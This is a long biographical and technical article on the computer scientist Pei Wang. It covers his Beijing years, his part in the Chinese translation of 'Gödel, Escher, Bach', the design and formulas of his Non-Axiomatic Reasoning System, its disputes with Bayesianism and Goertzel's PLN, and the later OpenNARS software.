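# Pei Wang: career, the NARS project and the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence

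## Peking University and the translation of "Gödel, Escher, Bach", 1983–1991

Pei Wang is a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia. Since the mid-1980s he has worked on one design for a thinking machine, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). He began it as a student in Beijing and continued it during a doctorate at Indiana University and several years in industry. It has since become an open-source project, OpenNARS, according to the short biography in *Pei Wang* from Digital Futures, a Stockholm research centre that has hosted him. Wang is also the founding chief executive editor of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*.

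Wang's career is of interest mainly because he has kept the same research direction for four decades while the field changed course several times. He defined intelligence in his Indiana dissertation, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (1995), and kept the definition with little change in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (2025). Few colleagues took it up. In the dissertation, Wang wrote that he had worked for more than ten years "without major signs of acceptance from the AI community". *Rigid Flexibility* (2006), his book setting out the whole system, repeats the sentence with ten years changed to twenty. Some of this distance was Wang's own choice, since he suggests in the book's preface that mainstream research may have been heading the wrong way. Journals and conferences still accepted his work, and his *Curriculum Vitae* lists papers at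 the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence conference in 1993 and 1994 and one in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2004.

Wang (2007) recounts in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online guide to the field, that AI began as an attempt to build a thinking machine, but most researchers turned to narrower problems in the 1970s and 1980s. The original aim is now called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a name that came into use after the work had begun. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 volume, Wang and Goertzel describe AGI research as treating intelligence as a general-purpose capability, including the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas. (Ben Goertzel had co-founded the start-up where Wang worked from 1998 to 2001.) Wang's own aim is a little more specific. He wants to build a system that follows the same principles as the human mind, regardless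 of its hardware or what it knows.

### What Wang means by intelligence

Those principles reduce to one, Wang's definition of intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with too little knowledge and too few resources for its tasks. The shortage has three parts. The system is finite, with a fixed capacity for processing information. It works in real time, so every task has some time pressure and a new one may arrive while the system is busy with another. It is also open, meaning that nobody restricts the content of the questions and information it receives, provided its language can express them, so a new fact may contradict what it already believes. In his later writings, Wang calls the three together the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, or AIKR.

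Someone cooking dinner in a borrowed kitchen is in this position. The cook has two hands and four burners, the guests arrive at seven whether or not the food is ready, and at half past six one of them phones to mention a nut allergy. No recipe covers the evening, so the cook guesses where the sieve is from experience of other kitchens and gives up on the dessert. The cook also adapts, by remembering for next time that the oven runs hot.

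Ordinary software also has limited time and memory, but in Wang's view its designers choose a limited class of problems for which these will be enough. When a problem falls outside that class, the program stops and waits for a person to intervene. A system built on AIKR has to treat full memory, conflicting facts and questions with no certain answer as routine. On this account, shortage and adaptation also depend on each other. A system with all the knowledge and computing power it could use would have no reason to change, and one that ran short but never learned would be acting as if it had enough.

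Wang accepts an odd consequence of this definition, which is that it measures no particular skill. A newly started system of this kind might solve nothing and still count as intelligent, and it could lose abilities it had acquired. A database program that outperforms every human clerk would not count. Many people would instead define intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems. Wang asks for whom the problems are hard. If they are hard for people, then databases and text editors became intelligent long ago. If they are hard for computers, then AI is always whatever nobody has managed to do yet. This is a fair objection to the rival definition, but it does less to explain why a system that keeps improving but stays poor at everything should be called intelligent.

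Wang acknowledges in the dissertation that the underlying ideas were not new either. Herbert Simon had written of "bounded rationality", the idea that real decision-makers cannot weigh every consequence of every choice, and Wang quotes similar proposals from the statistician I. J. Good, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. Wang claims originality for taking the three kinds of shortage together and designing every part of a system around them. Most projects deal with one at a time. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang's online book, gives examples: programs that forget things to save memory, logics that let a system withdraw a conclusion when new evidence comes in, and "anytime" algorithms, which keep improving an answer until someone interrupts them. Much of the later argument about Wang's work concerns whether the combination amounts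 to a theory of intelligence or to a demanding engineering specification.

For the machine itself Wang chose a reasoning system. In Wang's broad sense this is a program with five components:

- a formal language in which it stores what it knows and communicates with its users;
- a semantics, which settles what the words mean and how true a sentence is;
- inference rules, which produce new sentences from old ones;
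- a memory for questions and knowledge;
- a control mechanism, which decides what to work on next and with how much effort.

The first three make up the logic and the other two the control part. Wang does not claim that building a system this way is necessary or sufficient for it to have a mind. One argument for the choice is that a reasoning system belongs to no single subject area, so the designer cannot cheat with tricks that only work in one. Another, tactical argument is that the opposite assumption was taken for granted in most existing reasoning systems, and Wang hoped to make the contrast plain by "fighting in the backyard of the rival."

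The rival approach is the axiomatic system, familiar from school geometry. Its designer supplies axioms at the start that stay true forever, and the system derives every answer from them by sound rules, with enough memory and time for any derivation it needs. Wang's system has no axioms in this sense, hence the "non-axiomatic" in its name. New evidence can revise any belief it draws from experience, so none of its answers is guaranteed. Its formal logic reached its developed form only at Indiana, but the idea is older.

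### Student and lecturer in Beijing

Wang is nearly the only source for how much older. The account of his Peking University years comes from his curriculum vitae and from the acknowledgments in his 1995 dissertation, which he reused and expanded for his 2006 book. The two versions of the acknowledgments agree closely, but this adds little evidence because the second is based on the first.

Wang received a bachelor's degree in computer science from Peking University in 1983 and a master's in 1986. He left in 1991 after what he described as roughly twelve years there, so he probably arrived in about 1979. He became interested in AI as an undergraduate, when it was a new topic in China and his department taught no course on it. Wang wrote in his dissertation that none of the department's faculty worked on AI, but in his book he wrote that few did. Peking University dates its state key laboratory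 in AI, one of the country's earliest, to 1988 and its department of intelligence science to 2002, both after Wang had finished his degrees.

Wang had few books and even fewer experts to consult, so he read whatever he could find and worked out many of the ideas in conversation with friends, among whom he particularly thanks Bai Shuo. He later gave this isolation as part of the reason he never joined an established school and instead tried to build a theory from scratch. He also credited the atmosphere at the university. The Cultural Revolution had only recently ended, and he remembered students in every field challenging received theories and trying to build their own. He called his research a product of "Peking University in the 1980s" and doubted that he would have taken the same path anywhere else or at any other time. That claim can't be tested, and most students who were there at the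 time did not spend forty years on their own theory of intelligence. His point about isolation is more plausible, because a student with a supervisor in the field and access to current journals would probably have started from somebody else's problem.

Wang set down some preliminary ideas in a bachelor's thesis and stayed on as a graduate student to develop them. Professor Xu Zhuoqun, whose name also appears in English as Hsu Cho-Chun, found them promising and agreed to supervise. Wang got the idea of resource management from Xu's course on operating systems. An operating system divides processor time and memory among competing programs. The control part of NARS similarly divides time among the system's questions and beliefs, giving some more than others and changing the shares as circumstances change. Sun Huaimin of Beihang University, another member of the advisory committee, got Wang interested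 in symbolic logic, and logic became the other half of NARS.

Wang wrote his 1986 master's thesis, *A Reasoning System Capable of Handling Uncertainty*, in Chinese. Uncertainty was a problem for anyone who wanted a computer to reason about everyday matters, because classical logic deals with statements that are simply true or false, and most of what people know is neither. Wang wrote that the thesis already contained almost all the ideas of his 1995 dissertation, "though they were not developed nearly as fully there". In 2006 he described both the thesis and the dissertation as immature versions of the book.

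There is some reason to believe this. The thesis title already joins the two things that define NARS, a reasoning system and the handling of uncertainty, and the operating-systems course from the same period is a source for its treatment of resources. "A discover-oriented logic model", which Wang and Xu (as Hsu Cho-Chun) presented at an international computing conference in Beijing in July 1987, adds a little more support. It was the first presentation of the work to an international audience, a year after the thesis. The title suggests a logic for finding things out, whereas the standard logics of the day were for proving things from what was already given. This fits NARS, which often reaches conclusions that go beyond the evidence. Still, "almost all the ideas" is Wang's own judgement, made nine years afterwards, and he had a natural interest in seeing his work as unified. It is safest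 to take the claim as true of the general conception and leave open how much of the detail was there.

After Wang's master's degree, the department offered him a post as lecturer, which he held from September 1986 to April 1991. He wrote that he accepted because the university was so much like a home. Wang lists no publications between the 1987 paper and a 1993 conference paper, which appeared when he had been in the United States for two years.

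### The translation and the letters to Hofstadter

In the summer of 1986, Yan Yong, a fellow student, persuaded Wang to join a group translating *Gödel, Escher, Bach: an Eternal Golden Braid* into Chinese, a project that led to his move abroad. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had published the book in 1979 and won a Pulitzer Prize for it. He starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent set of axioms that a machine could check can yield every truth of arithmetic, and asks what this has to do with minds, consciousness and artificial intelligence.

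The book is very hard to translate. Dialogues alternate with technical and philosophical chapters, and the text is full of puns, acrostics, sentences about themselves and passages whose form mirrors their content. David Moser, a member of Hofstadter's research group, surveyed the difficulties in *Sze-chuan Pepper and Coca-Cola* (1991), an article on the Chinese version. Even the title is difficult, because the initials of the three names, G, E and B, recur in a different order in "Eternal Golden Braid", and a literal Chinese translation would lose them. The translators' subtitle begins with three characters read *ji yi bi*, which sound somewhat like the English letters G, E, B and roughly mean "a gathering of rare jades".

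The translation reached bookshops about ten years after that summer. Wang's curriculum vitae dates the Commercial Press edition to 1997 and lists Liu H. and Yan Y. among the co-translators. Liu H. is evidently Haoming Liu, now a professor of Chinese literature. Vassar College's *Haoming Liu* describes the translation as a collective project at Peking University in the 1980s in which Liu played "a central role". It dates publication to 1996 and describes the book as a steady bestseller in China ever since. Wang was therefore one of several translators, and probably not the leading one.

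While working on the translation, Wang unexpectedly found many of his own ideas in the book, beautifully expressed, and he wrote to Hofstadter. The two exchanged research papers, and both, by Wang's account, noticed a surprising overlap between their projects. Wang does not say in his dissertation's acknowledgments what the overlap was, but the dissertation gives some clues. It borrows from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the charge of "human chauvinism" against anyone who would call a machine intelligent only if it could pass for a person. It also repeats the book's joke, there called Tesler's Theorem, that AI is whatever has not been done yet. More broadly, both men wanted to describe the mind at a level above the brain's biology, so that something other than a brain could have a mind.

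The resemblance is weaker on axioms than the shared interest in Gödel might suggest. Gödel's theorem limits what can be proved even from secure axioms. Wang objects that a system dealing with the everyday world never has secure axioms, and his objection does not depend on Gödel's theorem.

Hofstadter arranged for Wang to join his group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition at Indiana University in Bloomington, and the university admitted him to its doctoral programme in computer science and cognitive science. Wang is the only source for the letters, but there is other evidence of the wider connection. According to Vassar College, Liu joined Hofstadter's centre in 1989, two years before Wang. The translation had evidently become a route from Beijing to Bloomington, which makes Wang's account easy to believe and slightly less unusual than it sounds on its own. Wang arrived in the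 United States in May 1991, when his theory was about five years old. He recorded that Hofstadter, his new adviser, did not share all his opinions about intelligence.

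## The Indiana dissertation and how NARS reasons, 1991–1995

The group Wang joined in Bloomington studied human thought by building small computer models of it. Hofstadter founded the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition and had directed it for more than twenty-five years when it compiled its online list of members. The center's *FARG Research Overview* names two questions behind all the group's projects: what a concept is, and how analogical thinking takes place. Copycat, a program Hofstadter developed with Melanie Mitchell, works on puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" Wang's colleagues included David Moser, who wrote about the Chinese translation, the philosopher David Chalmers, and Robert French, who had argued that Turing's test detects only human intelligence.

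Wang never listed his disagreements with Hofstadter, but his work suggests what they were. The centre aimed to model human thinking accurately, while Wang looked for principles that a machine could share with people and did not expect NARS to reproduce psychological data. Hofstadter also considered analogy central to thought, whereas in NARS it is one of several inference rules. They agreed that concepts have flexible boundaries that shift with use, and Wang likened the concepts in NARS to Copycat's "Slipnet", a network whose links change as the program runs.

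The two men kept returning to this common ground. *A logic of categorization* (Wang and Hofstadter, 2006) treats reasoning and categorization as two aspects of one process. Deciding whether chess is a sport, for instance, is both a classification and an inference. Wang's annotated list, *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, also includes a 2009 article comparing analogy in NARS with analogy in Copycat.

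### Truth from experience

The dissertation builds NARS from one kind of sentence, the inheritance statement. Written S → P in Wang's later notation, it means roughly "S is a kind of P", as in "a swan is a kind of bird". Each term inherits from the other. Birds inherit the instances of swans, since every swan is a bird, and swans inherit the properties of birds. Wang calls a term's instances its extension and its properties its intension, and both consist of other terms in the system's language.

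This is an old-fashioned way to write logic, closer to Aristotle's logic than to the predicate logic that replaced it. One reason Wang returned to it was a paradox that the philosopher Carl Hempel had pointed out in the 1940s. In predicate logic, "ravens are black" is equivalent to "whatever is not black is not a raven", so a green shirt seems to be evidence that ravens are black. In Wang's system the shirt counts neither for nor against that claim, partly because the 1995 version had no term for "non-raven".

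The larger departure is in how NARS defines truth. In the standard account, due to the logician Alfred Tarski, a model describes some domain and an interpretation links each term to something in the model. A sentence is true if it describes the model correctly. Wang objected that this requires a complete, consistent and unchanging description of the world, which a system short of knowledge never has. He instead proposed an "experience-grounded semantics", in which experience is the stream of sentences NARS receives. A statement is true to the degree that this experience supports it, and a term's meaning is its relations with other terms in that experience.

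On this account, the word "bird" has no meaning in a newly started NARS. It gains some meaning once somebody types in "a bird is an animal", and every further sentence about birds adds to it. The word will therefore have somewhat different meanings in two systems with different histories.

### Counting the evidence

To measure support, Wang counts cases. A shared instance or a shared property of S and P is a case in favour of S → P. An instance of S that is not an instance of P is a case against, and so is a property of P that S lacks. If w is the total amount of evidence and w+ the favourable part, then:

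- frequency: f = w+/w
- confidence: c = w/(w + k)

The constant k is a positive number that sets how far ahead the system looks, measured in further cases. With k = 1, suppose that three cases out of four favour a statement, and that a separate body of evidence then supplies six more, all favourable. The revision rule adds the counts:

| Evidence | w+ | w | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
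| First body | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Second body | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Pooled | 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Confidence measures how stable the frequency is as new evidence arrives. After the first four cases, one more could move the frequency down to 0.60 or up to 0.80. After ten, one more could move it only to between 0.82 and 0.91. A statement with frequency 0 and confidence 0.99 has a great deal of evidence against it.

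Real beliefs rarely come from an exact count. A user may enter the two numbers, or the system may derive them from other uncertain beliefs. Wang uses the idealised cases as a unit of measurement, so that 0.75 and 0.80 always mean "as if three tests out of four had succeeded", wherever the belief came from.

NARS also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice when it pools beliefs, because that would make a conclusion seem better supported than it is. It gives each input a serial number and attaches a short list of these numbers to every conclusion. It pools two beliefs only if their lists have no number in common. Otherwise, it keeps the belief with the higher confidence. The lists have a fixed length, so older sources drop off and some double counting can still occur.

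To choose between rival answers to a question such as "what is a bird?", NARS gives each answer a single score. Wang calls this score expectation, e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5, and it stays near 0.5 when there is little evidence. The ranking can depend on k. If one answer has two favourable cases out of two and another has five out of six, the first scores higher with k = 1, by 0.83 to 0.79. With k = 10 the second scores higher, by 0.63 to 0.58, because a larger k makes the system more cautious and so gives more weight to the answer with more evidence. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" and does not claim that any value is best.

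### Deduction and induction

In *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, Wang (2012) describes NAL as the logical part of NARS and an attempt to capture the patterns of valid inference in human thinking. The formulas here are from NAL2, the dissertation's version, which ran in the program NARS 3.0. Wang warned at the time that they were not final, and he later changed some of them.

Deduction passes along a chain. From M → P, with frequency f₁ and confidence c₁, and S → M, with f₂ and c₂, it yields S → P with:

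- f = f₁f₂/(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂)
- c = c₁c₂(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂)

In one run, Wang entered into NARS that Tweety is a bird and that birds are animals, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.80. NARS derived that Tweety is an animal, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

Induction generalises from a shared instance. From M → P and M → S it yields S → P, with f = f₁ and c = f₂c₁c₂/(f₂c₁c₂ + k). From the statements that swans are birds and that swans are swimmers, each again with frequency 1 and confidence 0.80, NARS derived that birds are swimmers with frequency 1 and confidence 0.64/1.64 = 0.39. The confidence is lower than before because swans are only one case, however certain the facts about them. With k = 1, a single induction cannot have a confidence above 0.50, while a deduction can approach 1.

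Confidence rises with more cases. Wang then told NARS that penguins are birds that swim and that doves are birds that do not. "Birds are swimmers" ended with a frequency of 0.67 and a confidence of 0.66, because two of the three cases supported it. "Swimmers are birds" reached a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.56, because doves do not swim and so are not evidence about swimmers.

A third rule, abduction, compares properties. Wang told NARS that sports are physical activities and that chess mostly is not. NARS gave "chess is a sport" a frequency of 0.20, then raised it to 0.60 after learning that sports and chess are both competitions. The 0.60 means that chess shares some properties of sports, not that 60% of chess games are sports. A reader cannot tell from the number alone whether it came from instances or properties.

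Mixing the two kinds of evidence causes a problem. If NAL2 is given the statement "a dove is not a swimmer", which Wang entered with frequency 0 and confidence 0.80, and the statement that swimmers are animals, its deduction formula yields "a dove is an animal" with frequency 0 and confidence 0.64, a fairly firm denial. Wang knew that inferences of this form are invalid for sets. He defended them on the ground that frequency 0 also means sharing no properties, and something with none of a swimmer's properties would have none of an animal's. But few people who type "a dove is not a swimmer" mean that doves and swimmers have no properties in common, and Wang's own test data suggest that he didn't either.

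### What to work on next

The rules determine which conclusions are possible, but NARS has no time to try every combination, so its control mechanism determines which conclusions it reaches. Every concept, belief and task (a question or new piece of information to process) has a priority between 0 and 1. A task with priority 0.8 gets twice as many steps as one with 0.4. Each item also has a durability, which sets how slowly its priority fades, so a user can mark a question as urgent but let its priority fade quickly.

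One step runs as follows:

1. NARS picks a concept, such as "bird", at random but with the odds in proportion to priority.
2. It picks a task filed under that concept in the same way.
3. It picks a belief filed there too. Two premises must share a term, so anything that can combine with the task is close at hand.
4. It applies whichever rule fits the pair.
5. It adjusts the priorities and files the conclusions as new tasks.

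A good answer lowers the priority of its question, and a belief that helped to produce a good result becomes easier to find next time. When a store is full, NARS removes the item with the lowest priority. Wang compared the scheme to Hofstadter's "parallel terraced scan", in which a program explores many paths at once and moves faster along the promising ones.

Questions have no deadlines and no final answers. NARS reports the best answer it has found so far and reports again if it finds a better one, though it may drop a question before finding any answer. Each step takes about the same time no matter how large the memory grows. This part of the design is less settled than the logic. The dissertation gives only verbal descriptions of the functions that set priorities, and Wang admitted that these functions were "by no means optimal" and still changing.

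### The dispute with Bayesianism

Wang's two numbers put him at odds with Bayesianism, the most influential theory of uncertain belief. Bayesians hold that beliefs come in degrees and study how those degrees ought to change with evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. They usually treat the degrees as probabilities and revise them by Bayes's theorem.

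Wang argued in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (1993) and *The Limitation of Bayesianism* (2004) that updating by Bayes's theorem is not a general method of revision. Every probability depends on background information that can't be recovered from the number. Bayes's theorem can take account of a new fact that the system's probabilities already cover, but it does not explain how to revise the background information, or how to merge two probabilities for the same statement that are based on different information. Suppose one source puts a frequency at 0.75 after four cases and another puts it at 1. If the second source saw six cases, the pooled frequency is 0.90, but if it saw six hundred, the pooled frequency is above 0.99. Pooling therefore requires the number of cases as well as the two frequencies. Wang sums up a related 2009 paper by saying that measuring the evidence for a belief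 properly takes two numbers.

Dempster-Shafer theory, a rival to Bayesianism, does leave room for ignorance, since a system can withhold part of its belief from every specific answer. *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (1994) criticizes the theory's rule for combining evidence, which multiplies where Wang thought it should add. If two separate samples each show three successes in four, pooling them gives six in eight, still 0.75. Dempster's rule, applied to two degrees of belief of 0.75, gives 0.90. A defender can answer that the rule suits a different problem. If two independent witnesses are each right three times in four and agree about a single event, their agreement justifies more belief than either account alone. Wang's example counts against using the rule to estimate frequencies, but it doesn't show a defect in the whole theory.

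Bayesians have a good reply, which is that they can store a probability distribution over all the possible frequencies instead of a single number. The spread of the distribution shows how much evidence lies behind it. If a Bayesian starts with a symmetrical distribution worth one imaginary case, half for and half against, and then adds the ten cases from the table, nine of them favourable, the probability that the next case is favourable is 9.5/11, or 0.86. The expectation formula in NARS gives the same figure. Wang himself noted that his formula matches earlier ones by the statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and that with k = 2 it becomes Laplace's rule for predicting the next trial.

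Wang rejected the Bayesian reading of that arithmetic. He argued that for a system always open to new evidence, it makes little sense to ask for the probability that a frequency is close to the "true" one, because there may be no such value. Many Bayesians would agree, and treat the distribution only as a guide to betting on future cases.

Wang's stronger argument is practical. A Bayesian model needs its possibilities specified in advance, but NARS has to handle terms that nobody anticipated, using whatever beliefs it has time to consult. This is a stronger objection to the textbook ideal than to programs that approximate it. Wang's own revision rule isn't fully general either, since it requires separate bodies of evidence and checks for overlap imperfectly. Adding up cases is easy to justify when they are observations, but harder when, as in the swan example, the amount added is 0.64 of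 a case, calculated by multiplying two confidences.

### Is it semantics at all?

Xi Li, from Wang's old university, raised a different objection in *A Non-Classical Syllogism with Self-control* (2012), arguing that experience-grounded semantics is really "pure syntax". Li held that a formal semantics should explain a language from outside, in a second language, but Wang defines the meaning of terms by further sentences in the same language. A record of every sentence NARS received, in order, would therefore fully account for its symbols without mentioning the world. Li added that NARS, viewed over its whole life, might count as an axiomatic system after all, or a sequence of them.

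Li criticized the alternative almost as strongly. The models in Tarski's approach are usually sets, and set theory is another formal system with its own axioms, so it does not connect to the world either. Li thought one could even build some Tarski-style semantics for NAL.

Wang seems never to have answered Li directly. Wang, Xiang Li and Patrick Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, repeat that the system's experience grounds its concepts, but they don't address the criticism. Wang's dissertation, however, had already addressed a similar argument, John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle imagined a person who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding any, and concluded that computers have syntax but no meaning. Wang replied that this assumes a symbol can get meaning only from an outside interpretation. He argued that the characters mean nothing to the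 person in the room because they have no connection with the person's earlier life and language. A system that started out in the room would have Chinese as its first language, and the characters would get their meaning from their relations in its experience.

The dissertation also responds to the charge that NARS is axiomatic underneath. A program need not share the properties of the machine it runs on, just as a computer can handle decimal numbers although its circuits are binary. NARS can run on an ordinary deterministic computer and still hold only revisable beliefs.

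This second answer is convincing, but the first leaves much of Li's point unanswered. If someone replaced "bird" with a nonsense word in every sentence, NARS 3.0 would behave the same way. Wang would accept that, since he holds that only relations matter. He also acknowledged that human words draw on sight and touch as well as on other words, and that a system with senses would have richer meanings. NARS 3.0 had only typed sentences, so its only link to actual birds was through the person typing.

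### What NARS 3.0 could do

NARS 3.0 was a C++ program of about 5,000 lines. It followed a Prolog version in 1986 and several Scheme versions in 1992 and 1993. On a Sun workstation, with 25 concepts in memory, each step took about a fiftieth of a second. The program accepted new sentences at any moment, revised its answers and combined different kinds of inference to reach them.

In one run, Wang gave NARS the premises that cats and dogs are animals, that dogs are pets and that dogs bark. NARS concluded that cats are pets and that cats bark, both with frequency 1 and confidence 0.31. Wang then added that animals are things and that pizza is a thing, and asked whether pizza barks. After several hundred steps, NARS answered yes, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.27.

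Wang defended the answer. He argued that NARS had no information about cheese or ovens, and that the same guess would have looked clever if he had typed "seal" instead of "pizza". With more experience, he said, the system would learn differences between pizzas and dogs and give less weight to the useless fact that both are things. This is a reasonable defence of the answer, but these runs could not test his prediction about a much better-informed system.

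Wang tested NARS 3.0 only on small examples, the largest with about twenty terms and a couple of hundred inputs. He argued that size should matter less than for other programs, because NARS never searches its whole memory, even when the memory is tiny. This explains why a larger NARS would keep running, but it doesn't show that the system would find the right belief among millions in time to be useful. Wang conceded that a program that simply counted the evidence would have worked better on the dissertation's examples.

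The language was also limited. NARS 3.0 handled only single terms, so it could not build "white bird" from "white thing" and "bird", or state that Mary and John are friends. Wang planned to add such compounds in the next version. He had no clear plan yet for beliefs about other beliefs, knowledge of how to carry out actions, senses, natural language or mathematics. He meant to keep other limits, and wrote that anyone who needed answers that were always correct and consistent should look for a different kind of system.

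## Webmind, Temple University and the NARS software, 1996–2026

Wang left Indiana in early 1996 and spent the next five years in industry. His curriculum vitae lists three short jobs, at Bhasha from February 1996, Brightware from November of that year and ExpLore Reasoning Systems from January 1998. In April 1998 he joined Intelligenesis, the New York start-up that later became Webmind, as a senior software engineer. He became its director of artificial intelligence in January 1999 and its director of research a year later.

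### Webmind's thinking machine

The founders of Intelligenesis wanted to build and sell "the world's first truly intelligent computer program", as Goertzel (2001) put it in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, an essay he wrote a week after the company closed. Goertzel started from his own "psynet model", in which a mind is a population of small software agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. He hoped to spread such a mind over many computers and let it read the internet. In the meantime, the company would make money by predicting financial markets from the news.

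By Goertzel's own account, the psynet model did not explain how to build a thinking machine. It left open what the agents should do, and Wang supplied part of the answer. Goertzel calls Wang the company's first paid employee and "our true AI guru", who arrived with a half-finished thinking machine of his own. Many aspects of NARS went into the Webmind AI Engine, mostly from 1999, when the company began to concentrate on specialised agents. Goertzel does not list them individually, but he describes Wang as an expert on logical reasoning, and the engine had a separate module for it.

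The finished design was nevertheless very different from NARS, in which Wang aimed to get learning, categorization and reasoning out of a single process. Goertzel made several processes work together. Agents resembling neural networks found loose associations, which then guided the reasoning, and a procedure modelled on evolution proposed new concepts for the reasoning agents to evaluate.

This assembly was hard to run. The staff grew to 130, about 60 of them in Brazil, where a team rewrote the core of the system from late 1999. Version 0.5, completed at the start of 2001, was the first in which all the modules worked together. It had over 750,000 lines of Java, about 150 times the length of NARS 3.0. It also had hundreds of interacting settings and ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it. Each problem made the other worse, since nobody could find good settings when every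 experiment took so long. Goertzel still considered the machine three-quarters finished, mainly because its design covered every aspect of mind in the psychology textbooks, though this did not show that the program could think.

The company's products used only pieces of the engine. The products included the market predictor, a program for sorting documents and a recommendation system for shoppers with vague requests, such as one for a fairly cheap computer with a very big monitor. Wang published a workshop paper on recommendation in 1998 and a book chapter in 2004 that applied the evidence measure of NARS to online shopping. He may well have worked on the recommendation system too, though Goertzel does not say who built it.

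Webmind ran out of money before the engine was ready. An overseas media company withdrew from a promised investment after eight months of negotiation, and part of a replacement deal collapsed when a scandal broke about one of the investors. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. It announced that it was "extremely likely" to file for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the US procedure for selling a failed company's assets. Goertzel blamed bad luck, weak marketing and the lack of an attractive product, and wished he had raised five years of funding at the start.

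Goertzel then tried to continue with a much smaller group. The Real AI Institute asked for $500,000 in donations by the end of August 2001 to cover a year's living expenses for a core team. Goertzel and Wang were to be the team's two scientists in the United States. The institute promised a "baby digital mind" by the end of March 2002. Wang had started teaching at Temple University by then.

### The disagreement about probability

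The most lasting product of the collaboration was Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a rival to Wang's logic. In *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues (2008) write that PLN began in joint work with Wang as an attempt at "a probabilistic analogue to NARS". PLN adopted NARS's inheritance statements and basic patterns of deduction, induction and abduction. Its beliefs also carry at least two numbers, a strength and a confidence, and one version of the confidence formula has the same form as Wang's.

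The disagreement was over the strength, which is a probability in PLN, while the frequency in NARS only summarizes past evidence. Goertzel and colleagues defend their choice with a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Cox assumed, for example, that the plausibility of a statement fixes the plausibility of its denial, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and of A given B. He showed that any measure meeting his conditions is ordinary probability on a different scale. The mathematician Michael Hardy later weakened the conditions but still had to assume that any two statements can be ranked by plausibility.

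Wang has some grounds to reject that assumption. A belief with frequency 0.9 and confidence 0.3 is not clearly stronger or weaker than one with frequency 0.7 and confidence 0.9, and NARS ranks them only when it has to choose. The theorem also supports PLN less than it seems to, because PLN itself adds a second number. PLN's creators agree with Wang that the standard Bayesian approach has no generally workable way to handle uncertainty about a probability.

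In practice, the main difference is that PLN also gives each term a probability. Suppose that 20% of animals are birds, 0.2% are swans and half swim, and that all swans are birds and swim. To generalise from swans to birds, PLN uses Bayes's theorem to calculate that swans make up 1% of birds. It then assumes that the other 99% swim about as often as animals in general, and gives "birds are swimmers" a strength of about 0.50. In the example from Wang's dissertation, NARS gave the same conclusion a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.39.

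PLN's answer is more sensible if the percentages are right, but a system must first obtain them. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, accepts that they depend on context. "Cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but less probable in cosmic physics, and a system will have to infer most such values instead of observing them. This is close to Wang's old complaint that every probability depends on background information.

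In his paper, Goertzel examines the case where the term probabilities are almost unknown. PLN's formulas then simplify, and for deduction the product of strength and confidence equals the product of frequency and confidence in NARS. The match is looser for induction. In the swan example, with premises of frequency 1 and confidence 0.80, the simplified PLN formula gives a product of 0.64 and NARS gives 0.39. The two systems are therefore closest when PLN has the least information about term probabilities, which was roughly the original intention.

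In 2008, Goertzel and colleagues wrote that NARS seemed to have "fundamental conceptual flaws", but they also called Wang the pioneer of uncertain term logic and acknowledged a considerable debt to him. Wang and Goertzel continued to work together afterwards, editing books and organising conferences.

### A teaching post at Temple

Wang joined Temple's computer science department in July 2001 as a visiting assistant professor, a title the university later changed to lecturer. He held the post until May 2008. Since September 2008 he has been an associate professor on the teaching track, which Digital Futures describes as a non-tenure-track position.

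The evidence is mixed on whether the post held back his research. All of Wang's research books appeared while he was at Temple, and he gradually gained collaborators. His curriculum vitae (CV) lists him as sole author of every conference paper from 1993 to 2010. Since 2014 all but three have had co-authors, several of them contributors to the NARS software. The CV does not record his teaching load or research funding, so it cannot show what a research professorship would have changed. The post at least let him continue a project that had few supporters without having to win tenure with it.

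### From the dissertation to OpenNARS

Wang kept developing NARS throughout his time in industry and demonstrated version 4.1 at the main American AI conference in July 2000. *Rigid Flexibility* (2006) describes the project as of version 4.3. *Non-Axiomatic Logic* (2013) formally defines the logic alone, and its second edition appeared in September 2025.

The 2013 book corrected the fault in the dissertation's deduction rule that had led NARS to deny that a dove is an animal. The later version, as Hammer (2022) gives it in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, is:

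- f = f₁f₂
- c = f₁f₂c₁c₂

The frequency of "a dove is a swimmer" is 0, so the conclusion about doves and animals now also has a confidence of 0 and gives NARS no information. The result of the Tweety example is unchanged, because both of its premises have frequency 1. Goertzel's comparison uses the older formula. With the newer one, the products for deduction no longer match when the premises have frequencies between 0 and 1.

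Wang also worked through the list of things NARS 3.0 could not do. A 2001 paper introduced a higher-order version of the logic, and later papers covered time and causation, emotion, self-awareness and perception. Wang did much of this work with Patrick Hammer, who became the software's main developer. In 2016, Hammer, Tony Lofthouse and Wang described version 1.7.0 of OpenNARS, which is written in Java. Hammer and Lofthouse presented a leaner offshoot, OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), in 2020.

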